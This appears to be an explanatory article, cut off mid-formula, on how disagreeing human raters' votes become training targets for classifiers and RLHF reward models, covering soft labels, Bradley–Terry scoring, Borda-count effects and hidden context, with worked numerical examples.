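# Soft labels, distributional reward models and jury learning for subjective preferences

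## How the votes of many raters become one training target

Many AI systems learn from human judgments. To build a filter for hateful comments, a company pays people to read thousands of comments and mark each one as hateful or acceptable. To improve a chatbot, it shows people two answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. Research papers call these people raters, annotators or labelers. The program that learns from their choices is called a model, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those choices.

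Raters often disagree. The standard procedure treats the majority's choice as the right answer and discards the other votes. This does little harm when those votes were mistakes, but more when the raters differed in taste or values, for example over what counts as an insult or how frank advice should be. Several methods now keep more of the disagreement. Soft labels record how the votes split. Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for an answer instead of a single score. Jury learning lets a system's developers choose whose votes count.

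### Five raters and two answers

A user tells a chatbot that twelve literary agents have rejected her novel and asks whether she should keep sending it out. The chatbot drafts two answers. The blunt one is that twelve rejections point to a fault in the opening chapters, and that she should rewrite them before approaching anyone else. The gentle one gives the same advice but begins with sympathy and mentions rewriting only at the end. Of the five raters who compare the two, Ana, Bilal and Chen prefer the blunt answer, and Dora and Emil prefer the gentle one.

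Even the full list of names and choices leaves out some of what the raters thought. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots from human preferences, describes rating forms with eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers then reduce the rating to a choice between A and B. An eight-step scale has no midpoint, so a rater who finds the answers equally good must still pick one. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the other, so all five raters may have thought both answers poor.

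A soft label gives each answer its share of the votes, here (0.6, 0.4). It omits the number of raters, so 3 votes out of 5 and 600 out of 1,000 produce the same label, although five votes are weak evidence of what anyone else prefers. If 60% of all users preferred the gentle answer, a majority of five randomly chosen raters would still prefer the blunt one about 32% of the time.

Soft labels also omit who cast each vote, and this loses more information as the number of items grows. Suppose the five raters judge a hundred requests for advice and split 3–2 on every one. Dora and Emil may have been outvoted all hundred times, or the minority may have changed from one request to the next, so that everyone was in the majority fairly often. The hundred soft labels can be identical in both cases.

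Keeping only the winner gives the hard label, (1, 0). This also discards the margin, so a 3–2 split looks the same as a 5–0 sweep. Later researchers can't reverse these steps, so a dataset's publisher determines much of what they can do with it. HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated chatbot answers from Nvidia, at first contained only the mean of its raters' scores; a later update added the individual ratings, as Xu, Santosh and Plank note in *Position* (2025).

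### Why the raters disagree

A 3–2 split can come about in at least three ways.

Some disagreement between raters comes from mistakes. A rater might hit the wrong button or stop reading after the first line. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes such cases as noise, unwanted variation that hides an item's true label. The remedy is to find and correct the mistakes and improve the rating procedure.

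Other items are unclear. The instructions may be incomplete. If they don't say whether to reward kindness or usefulness, each rater has to guess. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", in which a rater without guidance could mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation. The item itself may also lack information. Whether a comment with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the rater may not know. Ordinary wording can be ambiguous too. Xu and colleagues cite a case in which 100 raters judged whether a statement that technological advances come in waves implies that advances in electronics do too. Of the 100, 82 said it did, 17 thought the question was open, and one saw a contradiction, because they had read the link between "electronics" and "technological advances" differently.

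Some raters also disagree because they want different things. Even with clear instructions, all the context and a second look, Dora and Emil still prefer to hear bad news gently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes this kind of disagreement statistically. The usual model assumes that each item j has one true label, μ_j, which raters report with some error. For subjective tasks, the paper replaces μ_j with μ_ij, the label that rater i believes is correct for item j. Raters can still misreport their own views and items can still be ambiguous, but the model no longer assumes a single true label that all raters are trying to report.

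Vote counts alone cannot separate these causes, and extra evidence helps only partly. One check is to ask the same rater twice, since a rater should repeat a real preference but not a slip. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) mentions work that uses raters' consistency with themselves in this way. Raters can also give written reasons. In a study by Weber-Genzel and others, cited by Xu and colleagues, these helped to explain a disagreement but did not always settle whether it was an error. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports a finding that managers of rating projects often treat all low-agreement items as errors, when low agreement on a large scale more likely points to ambiguous or impossible tasks. This habit seems especially doubtful for comparisons of chatbot answers, since Zhang and others (2025) traced most disagreements in two preference datasets to something other than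 pure error.

### What a majority vote is good for

Voting works very well against mistakes. The classical result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one correct and neither more likely beforehand, where each voter independently picks the correct answer with the same probability p, above one half. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) states that the probability of a correct majority then rises with the number of voters and tends to 1. With p = 0.8, a single rater is right 80% of the time and a majority of five about 94% of the time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) also proves that majority rule minimises the error under these conditions. A refinement dating back to Dawid and Skene (1979) estimates each rater's reliability from the votes themselves and weights the votes accordingly.

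The assumption that raters make errors independently is less likely to hold for unclear items, because raters who lack the same piece of context are likely to make the same mistake. Better instructions or more context might fix this, but adding raters will not.

The theorem does not apply to differences of taste, because p is the probability of picking the correct answer, and neither answer to the novelist is correct apart from somebody's preference. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) relate majority labels to epistemic voting, the branch of voting theory that treats ballots as noisy reports of a fact. They consider soft labels more natural where the right label depends on the rater's own experience. Weighting raters by reliability can make things worse on questions of taste, because a procedure that looks for one hidden truth will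 probably class Dora and Emil as error-prone if they regularly side against the other three.

Majority rule has a different defence in matters of taste. If everybody must receive the same answer, the blunt answer pleases three people and the gentle one pleases two. This holds for the public at large only if the raters resemble it. *Dealing with Disagreements* argues that people with the most relevant experience for a task may be scarce on general crowd-work platforms and so lose any majority vote there. Older adults are an example, since most crowd workers are younger and can see ageing differently. It is also doubtful that everybody must receive the same answer, since a chatbot replies to each user separately. Even a court, which has to issue one ruling, records the dissenting opinions, as Xu and colleagues observe.

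### From noise to an end in itself

Researchers were slow to accept the idea of keeping disagreement among raters. Xu and colleagues divide the history into three stages, which the full title of their position paper names as noise, signal and *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. Before the 1990s, on their account, experts labelled narrow tasks such as parsing sentences, everyone assumed a single correct solution, and disagreement counted as error. Crowdsourcing then brought in large numbers of ordinary raters, tasks such as detecting hate speech involved matters of opinion, and some researchers began to use the variation as a signal that could improve a model. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank named this "human label variation", avoiding "disagreement" because that word implies that the views cannot all hold. The *Selbstzweck* stage is more a proposal than history.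 Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve variation because it embodies the plurality of human values, which presumably means preserving it even where it does not improve accuracy. They offer no new experiments for this and concede that it requires more money and computation. Current practice is different, since the major public preference datasets, they write, either have one rater per item or merge the votes into a single label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is more cautious and does not class observed variation wholly as signal or wholly as noise, which seems right given how hard the two are to separate.

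### From votes to a chatbot's behaviour

A comment filter can learn directly from labels, but a chatbot needs a further step because it writes new answers that no rater has seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons like the novelist's and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score, r. They then adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, so that its answers get high scores. The chatbot is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request.

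The link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For the five votes on the novelist's request alone, the best fit is P = 0.6, where the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The hard label is equivalent to a unanimous vote, so training on it alone keeps increasing the gap without reaching a best value.

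So a reward model with one score per answer can still retain a vote share, provided it learns from all the votes, but not the reason for that share. Three raters who always prefer the blunt answer and two who never do produce the same score gap as five raters who each pick it 60% of the time.

If training rewards only the score, the chatbot learns to give the blunt answer every time, because that answer scores 0.41 higher. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the chatbot's starting behaviour, and the weight of that penalty determines how often the chatbot still gives the gentle answer. Suppose these are the only two answers and they start out equally likely. Under the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), a weight of 1 makes the best policy give the blunt answer 60% of the time, the same as its vote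 share. A weight of 0.1 raises this to about 98%. Bachmann and colleagues remark that RLHF resolves disagreement between raters only implicitly. In this example, developers resolve it when they set the penalty weight, which the five raters did not vote on.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which here are the vote shares. If a reward model is calibrated, then across all the pairs for which it predicts 0.6, the favoured answers received 60% of the votes. This is an average, so it can hide large errors, since half the pairs might have a true share of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Calibration also applies only to the reward model's predictions. To assess the chatbot's replies, Xu and colleagues suggest a measure they call pluralism fidelity, which compares the distribution of a model's outputs with the distribution of human responses in the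 same context. A chatbot trained with a perfectly calibrated reward model can still do badly on this measure, as the novelist's blunt chatbot does.

Copying the vote shares does not guarantee that more people get what they want, either. Suppose users divide 60–40, as the raters did. A rule that always picks the answer with the larger share gives everyone the blunt answer, which suits 60% of them. A rule that draws answers in proportion to the votes gives the gentle answer 40% of the time regardless of who is asking, so it suits only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To beat both, a system would have to find out which users resemble Dora and Emil, and the soft label no longer contains that information. Every method for handling disagreement therefore has to specify both what the training target records and what rule turns it into a decision.

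## Training classifiers on vote shares: images, hate speech and sexism

A classifier sorts items into fixed categories, such as hateful and acceptable comments or photographs of cats and dogs. It first computes a probability for each category, and these probabilities have the same form as a soft label. The simplest way to keep the raters' disagreement is therefore to train the classifier to reproduce the vote shares. The classifier usually still picks the category with the highest probability.

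### Two ways to train on the same votes

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the predictions fit the target badly. For soft labels the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Here p(y) is the share of raters who chose category y, q(y) is the probability the classifier gives to y, and the sum runs over all categories. Suppose three of five raters call a comment hateful, so p = (0.6, 0.4). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.67 for a prediction of (0.6, 0.4), 0.98 for (0.9, 0.1), and 1.85 for (0.99, 0.01). The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the vote share. Under the hard label (1, 0), the loss is −log q(hateful), which keeps falling as q(hateful) approaches 1.

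The loss is 0.67 even when the prediction matches the votes exactly, because cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the votes, which measures how evenly they split and is unaffected by training. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes and the prediction, which is zero when they match.

Developers can also train on individual votes. Before each epoch (one pass through the training data), they draw one rater's vote at random for every item and use it as a hard label. The loss for a drawn vote y is −log q(y). Since y is drawn with probability p(y), the average loss over many draws is Σ p(y) × (−log q(y)), which is the soft-label loss. For the comment above and a prediction of (0.6, 0.4), about six draws in ten give a loss of 0.51 and four in ten give 0.92, for an average of 0.67.

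Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this equality in *Same Target, Different Basins* and calculate how much noise the sampling adds. At the classifier's output, the squared difference between a single vote's correction and the soft label's averages 1 − Σ p(y)². This is 0.48 for the 3–2 comment and zero for a unanimous one, so sampling adds noise only to items that raters disagree about.

The equality also shows that hard labels can preserve minority votes. If each item is labeled with the vote of one randomly chosen rater, the minority's votes stay in the data, spread over many items. They are lost when each item is given its majority label instead. The same holds for reward models, which can learn from vote shares or from single votes.

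### The case for soft labels

Much of the experimental work uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Peterson and colleagues released in 2019. It adds more than 500,000 human judgments to 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, or about 50 per photograph. Peterson and colleagues showed the value of training on the resulting distributions. They had also already experimented with sampled votes, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh acknowledge.

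Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, go further and argue that where raters legitimately disagree, the vote distribution is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. They compared soft and hard labels on three datasets: 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs, chosen to cover the whole range from agreement to dispute; ChaosNLI, with 3,113 sentence pairs, each judged by 100 raters on whether one sentence followed from the other; and POPQUORN, with 3,700 texts, each scored for politeness by about seven raters. To isolate the effect of the labels, they passed every item through a large pretrained network that they left unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on top of it. They tuned the soft-label and hard-label versions separately and ran each with ten random seeds.

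Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on all three datasets. The divergence fell by 32% on the photographs (from 0.596 to 0.406), 13% on the sentence pairs (from 0.367 to 0.319) and 16% on politeness (from 0.430 to 0.361), or about 20% on average. The abstract gives an average of 32%, which matches the figure for the photographs alone. Accuracy, or how often the classifier's top category matches the majority's, rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

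The fall in divergence is unsurprising, since the soft-label classifier was trained to reduce it and the hard-label one was not. A less circular test is whether the classifier is more uncertain about the items that people dispute. Singh and colleagues measured the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes. Soft labels raised it from 0.353 to 0.493 on the photographs and from 0.130 to 0.284 on the sentence pairs, though at 0.284 the classifier still predicts poorly which sentence pairs people will dispute.

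They wrongly argue that reversing the divergence, so that it weights errors by the classifier's probabilities instead of the vote shares, would turn a split of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into a prediction of (1, 0, 0). Both versions reach their minimum of zero when the prediction equals the vote shares. The two give different results only when the classifier cannot match the vote shares exactly.

Their main claim is also stronger for some datasets than for others. A blurred photograph shows either a cat or a dog, regardless of what the raters think, so the vote share measures how hard the picture is to read. No comparable fact settles whether a request is polite. The same loss suits both cases, but the vote share is a plausible ground truth only for politeness.

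It makes sense that accuracy hardly moved. A vote share and its majority label put the same category first, so two classifiers that had learned them perfectly would choose the same categories. A platform therefore gains little from soft labels unless it uses the probabilities and not just the top category, for example by sending a moderator every comment that at least 30% of people would probably find hateful.

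### What three votes can miss

Few datasets have 50 or 100 votes per item. Hate speech datasets commonly have three, which is a very small sample of the public.

If 30% of people would dissent from the majority view of a comment, three randomly chosen raters will all side with the majority 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all dissent 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so their votes will be unanimous 37% of the time. Dissenters will make up most of the three raters 21.6% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). Exactly one rater will dissent, which gives the vote share closest to the true 30%, only 44.1% of the time.

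The soft label for any one comment is often far off, and 37% of the time it is identical to a hard label. But it is correct on average. Over many similar comments the dissenting share averages 30%, and a classifier that recognises the similarity can learn that figure. Majority labels match the dissenters' view only 21.6% of the time, so a classifier trained on them underestimates the minority. Adding raters makes the underestimate worse, as the figure falls to 16.3% with five raters and about 0.1% with fifty.

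With only three raters, hard labels still carry some information about the split. By the same calculation, a classifier would learn a probability of 0.216 for comments with 30% dissent and about 0.425 for comments with 45% dissent. Both probabilities are lower than the actual dissent, but they are in the right order. This may be one reason soft labels have made less difference than one might expect on datasets with three raters.

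### Passing on the votes one at a time

This averaging depends on the classifier not memorising each item's label, and large networks memorise easily. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether training on individual votes helps. They simulated sparse data by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes for each CIFAR-10H photograph from its full distribution, then trained an image network on either the resulting vote shares or the separate votes. They tried three versions of separate-vote training. The first drew one of the photograph's votes at random in each epoch. The second, which they call multipass, cycled through the votes in a fixed, shuffled order. The third repeated multipass with a different shuffle. They scored every network by its cross-entropy against the raters' distributions for unseen photographs, where lower is better.

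With five votes per photograph, soft labels scored 0.586, random votes 0.560 and multipass 0.565, where lower is better. With ten votes, the scores were 0.579, 0.549 and 0.537. Training on separate votes did better than soft labels in all twelve comparisons across the four sample sizes. When the networks trained on the full distributions, random votes and soft labels scored about the same (0.505 and 0.510), and majority labels scored much worse (0.728). Gheibi and Ghazizadeh conclude that separate votes help when votes are scarce and match soft labels when votes are plentiful.

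The line between scarce and plentiful votes is less clear than this suggests. Multipass also won with 50 votes per photograph, by 0.524 to 0.563, and 50 is about as many as the full dataset has for each photograph. Redrawing 50 votes from a pool that size adds some sampling error, which might explain part of the gap. But soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which looks like chance variation between runs. As the paper acknowledges, five runs per setting were too few for any single comparison to pass the correction for multiple testing.

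Random votes and soft labels have the same expected loss, so any difference between their results must arise during training. The networks trained on separate votes settled in flatter minima, where small changes to their weights raised the loss less. Random noise alone does not explain this, because multipass produced equally flat minima without drawing votes at random during training. Changing the label often does seem to matter. When the experimenters redrew each photograph's vote only every 50 epochs in 200-epoch training runs, the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669, most of the way to the score for majority labels. This may be because a changing label gives the network less opportunity to memorise the accidents of a small sample. However, all this evidence comes from photographs, where people disagree about what they see rather than what they value.

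### Hate speech

In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) reported large gains on more subjective material. They trained two pretrained language networks, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, to detect hate speech, abusive language, irony and an article's stance on a controversial topic. They compared soft labels with majority labels and with a majority vote among separate classifiers, one per rater. One of their measures was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones. An F1 score combines the share of flagged comments that belong in a category with the share of that category's comments that the classifier finds.

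On hate speech, soft labels raised BERT's macro-F1 from 47.8 to 71.0. This gain is weak evidence for the value of disagreement, because the majority-label version's accuracy of 91.5% and macro-F1 of 47.8 are the scores of a classifier that marks every post as acceptable. BERT's majority-label scores on abusive language fit the same pattern. RoBERTa's results were mixed, and its macro-F1 on abusive language fell from 61.2 to 49.0. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human distributions on all four datasets, but Muscato and colleagues built those distributions with softmax, an exponential rescaling, instead of using the plain vote shares. For counts of two and one, softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27, while the plain shares are 0.67 and 0.33.

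*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found no gain in accuracy on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters had marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half the posts. The researchers trained three versions of the language model BERT, the first on majority labels and the second on soft labels. The third followed a design from *Dealing with Disagreements*, with one shared network and a separate output layer, or head, for each of 106 raters. Each head learned only from its own rater's labels. To classify a new post, the researchers averaged the probabilities from all the heads.

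| HateXplain test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, split posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers on splits between hate speech and offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the damage and that the remedy is to collect ratings differently, for example on a graded scale of harm. Their accuracy figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because the tests treat the majority label as correct. A classifier that sides with the dissenter in a 2–1 split is therefore marked wrong. Soft labels favour the same category as majority labels, so there was little reason to expect them to raise accuracy. With soft labels, confidence in wrong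 answers did fall, from 0.710 to 0.648. This fits a 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues, which, according to Muhumuza and colleagues, found that soft labels generally improve calibration.

The version with one head per rater kept the most information during training, but lost it by averaging the 106 heads just before the decision. Most of the 106 raters had never seen the post being classified. Muhumuza and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a method which lets developers weight chosen groups of raters, as jury learning does, would be a fairer test, but HateXplain lacks the necessary information about its raters.

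They also stress that 405 of the 950 split test posts, or 42.6%, divided raters only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. They take this as a sign that people draw the line at different points. That may well be right, but the other 57.4% had at least one vote for "normal", so more of the disagreement was over whether the post was harmful at all.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

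To see what soft labels do, researchers have to measure the distance between predictions and votes separately for split and unanimous items. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did this in *What Majority Labels Hide*, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, each with majority labels, with soft labels and with one head per rater. They tested every version on each dialect and on all three combined.

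That gave 16 comparisons with majority labels, eight for soft labels and eight for the rater heads. In all 16, the difference in macro-F1 was within the margin of error. As with the photographs, the new targets barely changed the quality of the yes-or-no decisions.

Bazaid and Zubiaga measured the distance between predicted and actual votes as 2|s − ŝ|, where s is the share of raters who called a comment sexist and ŝ is the predicted share. Soft labels brought the networks' predictions closer to the raters' votes on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. For MARBERT on the combined test set, the distance fell by 0.258 on contested comments and rose by 0.104 on unanimous ones. Because 69% of the comments were unanimous, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall distance fell by only 0.007, well within the margin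 of error.

Soft labels probably made the predictions less extreme everywhere. Moving a prediction toward the middle brings it closer to a 2–1 vote and further from a 3–0 vote, even if the network can't tell contested comments from unanimous ones. The soft-label version of AraBERT predicted a split vote for 56% of the Egyptian comments, while the raters had split on 25%. Bazaid and Zubiaga also calculated how often a contested comment gets a more uncertain prediction than a unanimous one, where guessing would give 0.5. The soft-label networks reached 0.60 to 0.66, the majority-label networks 0.58 to 0.65, and a simple model based on word frequencies 0.59 to 0.60. Soft labels therefore improved the ranking slightly, but none of these systems could reliably identify contested comments.

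The drop in performance on unanimous comments is probably smaller than it appears, because three raters can agree when the public doesn't. If 10% of people would call a comment sexist, there is a 72.9% chance that three random raters will all say it isn't. A network that predicts exactly 0.1 then has an average distance of 0.29 from the three-person votes, while one that predicts 0 has an average distance of only 0.20, so the less accurate description of the public gets the better score. This matters less if the aim is to match those particular three raters, which was the study's aim.

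Bazaid and Zubiaga also gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, the raters' definition of sexism and some examples, and asked it how many of three raters would answer yes. Its average distance from the votes on the combined test set was 0.398, smaller than that of any network they had trained. But it scored only 0.601 at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones, compared with 0.600 for the word-frequency model. The rater heads were no better at finding contested comments, because their predictions tended to match.

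### A gain with more than one possible cause

Soft labels had a clearer benefit in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026). At least three people judged whether each of its 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration contained an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated. With soft labels, the classifier's recall, the share of enthymemes it found, rose from 0.608 to 0.706 on the test set.

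The test set held 149 tweets, about a third of them enthymemes, so the improvement is roughly five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest, recall fell from 0.671 to 0.648. The loss function changed along with the labels. The hard-label classifier used cross-entropy with extra weight on the rarer category, while the soft-label classifier used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. Pastor and Oostdijk say that their results do not isolate the contribution of disagreement.

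Their soft labels came from the Dawid–Skene method, which weights raters by their estimated reliability, rather than from vote shares. A probability of 0.3 therefore means a 30% chance that the answer is correct, not that 30% of people hold it. Because the method tends to treat regular dissenters as unreliable, its soft labels can give a minority view less weight than a plain vote share would.

### Who dissented, and why

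A plain vote share does not record who dissented. On the Moroccan test set of Bazaid and Zubiaga, one rater called 35% of the comments sexist, while the other two called 53% and 54% sexist. When two of the three called a comment sexist, the dissenter was probably more often the first rater than either of the others, but the soft label is (0.67, 0.33) whoever dissented. An evaluation score that pools the three raters also would not show that GPT-5.6 Terra's yes-or-no judgments matched the first rater's 73% of the time and the other two raters' 83% to 85% of the time.

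The choice of raters can also change what a given share means. Pastor and Oostdijk had different trios of raters label different batches of tweets under the same guidelines. Agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they attribute most of the variation to who was in each trio rather than to the tweets. A 2–1 split is probably better evidence that a tweet is contested when it comes from a trio that rarely disagrees than from one that often does.

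A vote share also does not separate taste from error. Pastor and Oostdijk's raters reported that the quality of their work dropped after two hours a day, and a tired rater's vote counts as much as anyone else's. The best evidence on this point comes from the words that HateXplain's raters highlighted as the reason for their choice, which the vote share leaves out. Muhumuza and colleagues compared these highlights on posts that divided raters between hate speech and offensive. In 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading is unlikely to produce this much overlap, although two careless readers might well mark the same word in a short post with one obvious slur.

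Asking raters the same question twice gives a rough estimate of how much of their disagreement is error. Bazaid and Zubiaga showed their raters 96 comments a second time, and the raters gave the same answer 93.4% of the time on average. That matches a slip rate of about 3.4% per vote, assuming slips are random and equally likely on every comment. At that rate, three raters with identical views would split on about 10% of the comments. The actual raters split on 34.1%, so slips are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, though the slip rate would be an underestimate if some raters repeated an earlier answer from memory, as they may have. The estimate applies only to the dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which 2–1 votes contain a slip.

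## The college admissions assistant: when one score hides a minority's need

A company builds a chatbot to guide high school students through college admissions and trains it on customers' feedback. The feedback includes whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Its answers become slightly more useful to most students, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

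Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, invented this case to show what can go wrong when a reward model lacks some of the information behind raters' choices. They call the missing information hidden context. In this case, it is family income, which affects how students vote but is not available to the reward model.

They suggest that 80% of the customers might be high-income, but don't quantify what each group gains. The utilities below, which measure how much an answer benefits a student, are illustrative.

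| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the grant | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Omit the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Including the grant has the higher mean score because a large benefit to a fifth of the students outweighs a small inconvenience to the rest, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20.

### What the vote share leaves out

Soft labels do not change this outcome. With a vote share of 0.8 for omission, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores omission higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The model uses every low-income student's vote, and its predicted probability equals the vote share, but inclusion scores higher only if it gets more than half of the votes.

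As with the novelist's two answers, the score gap doesn't show whether each rater is undecided or the raters are split into two groups with firm preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted scores as those of a "mythical user" whose utilities best explain everyone's choices together. Here the mythical user has a moderate preference for omitting the grant, which describes neither group well.

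The votes would also be the same if the grant were worth 3 to a low-income student instead of 10, but the mean utility of including it would then be 0.6, and leaving it out would be the better answer on average. The break-even value is 4, and the 80–20 vote doesn't show whether the true benefit is above or below it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general by comparing two populations in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its mean is 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its mean is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B. Even with unlimited data, a procedure that receives only comparisons must therefore give both populations the same scores, and it will rank the answers wrongly for at least one of them.

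Numerical ratings could help. If students rated each answer and the company fitted scores to the ratings by least squares, the scores would converge on the mean ratings. With honest ratings on a common scale, those would be 2 for the answer with the paragraph about the grant and 0.8 for the answer without it. But high-income students who find that paragraph tedious could exaggerate by rating the answer without it at 10 instead of 1. If they all did, its mean would rise to 8. Nobody can gain by exaggerating in a simple vote between two answers.

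### A voting rule inside the reward model

A reward model scores all of a chatbot's possible answers to a question on one scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks these answers by their Borda count. If p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, the Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all the other answers b.

Training stops when each answer's total predicted wins against all its opponents equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. Adding the usual penalty on large scores doesn't change the ranking.

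The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models are neural networks that generalise from limited data, so their rankings will only approximate the Borda count. Rajkumar and Agarwal had proved similar results in 2014 without considering hidden context. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting rules and auctions, cites the Borda result as evidence that developers can build a voting rule into their training even when they mean to stay neutral.

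The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose a student asks how to pay for college, and the company compares three answers. Answer A covers merit scholarships, B covers every kind of aid, and C covers only grants for low-income families. 60% of the raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count |
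|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: merit scholarships | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: every kind of aid | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: low-income grants | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. If the company removes C from the comparisons, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the highest score instead, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

This example also shows that soft labels can't always preserve vote shares. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. With a single score per answer, the model can match the vote share for one pair, but here it can't match all three pairs at once.

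The Borda count can favor a minority. B was the first choice of only 40% of the raters, and it won because nobody ranked it last. It seems harder to defend letting the winner depend on which other answers the company happened to include. The company could instead apply a rule such as Copeland's to the same vote shares. Copeland's rule counts how many other answers each answer beats, and would choose A with or without C. It would not help in the Pell Grant case, because with only two answers it also follows the majority.

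Raters can also manipulate the Borda count, as voting theorists have long known. Supporters of A could pretend to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them, or a fifth of all raters, did this, B's Borda count would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid raters who see a few random pairs probably have little reason to bother, and wouldn't know which answers to vote against. Customers who know that their feedback trains the product might organise more easily.

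### When the scores follow the average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by mean utility if the differences between a rater's utility for each answer and that answer's mean are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. The proof also requires a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy.

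Differences in need do not meet these conditions, though slips and passing moods might come close. In the Pell Grant case, the utility of including the grant is 2 below the mean for high-income students and 8 above it for low-income students. The utility of omitting it is 0.2 above the mean for high-income students and 0.8 below it for low-income students. These differences from the mean are distributed differently for the two answers, and a student's difference on one answer reveals their difference on the other. The theorem is therefore reassuring mainly where disagreement resembles random error.

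The scores can be unreliable even when the majority favours the answer with the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three new answers. A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90%, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the rest. C has a utility of 2 for everybody. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean in every pair. A is preferred to each of the others by 60% of people, and B is preferred to C by 90%. But B has a Borda count of 0.65 and A only 0.6, so the reward model scores B above A, even though A has the higher mean and most people prefer it.

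### From a small gap to a near-certain answer

Once the answers have scores, the weight β of the Kullback–Leibler penalty determines how strongly the chatbot favours the higher-scoring one, as in the novelist's case. The best policy π is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

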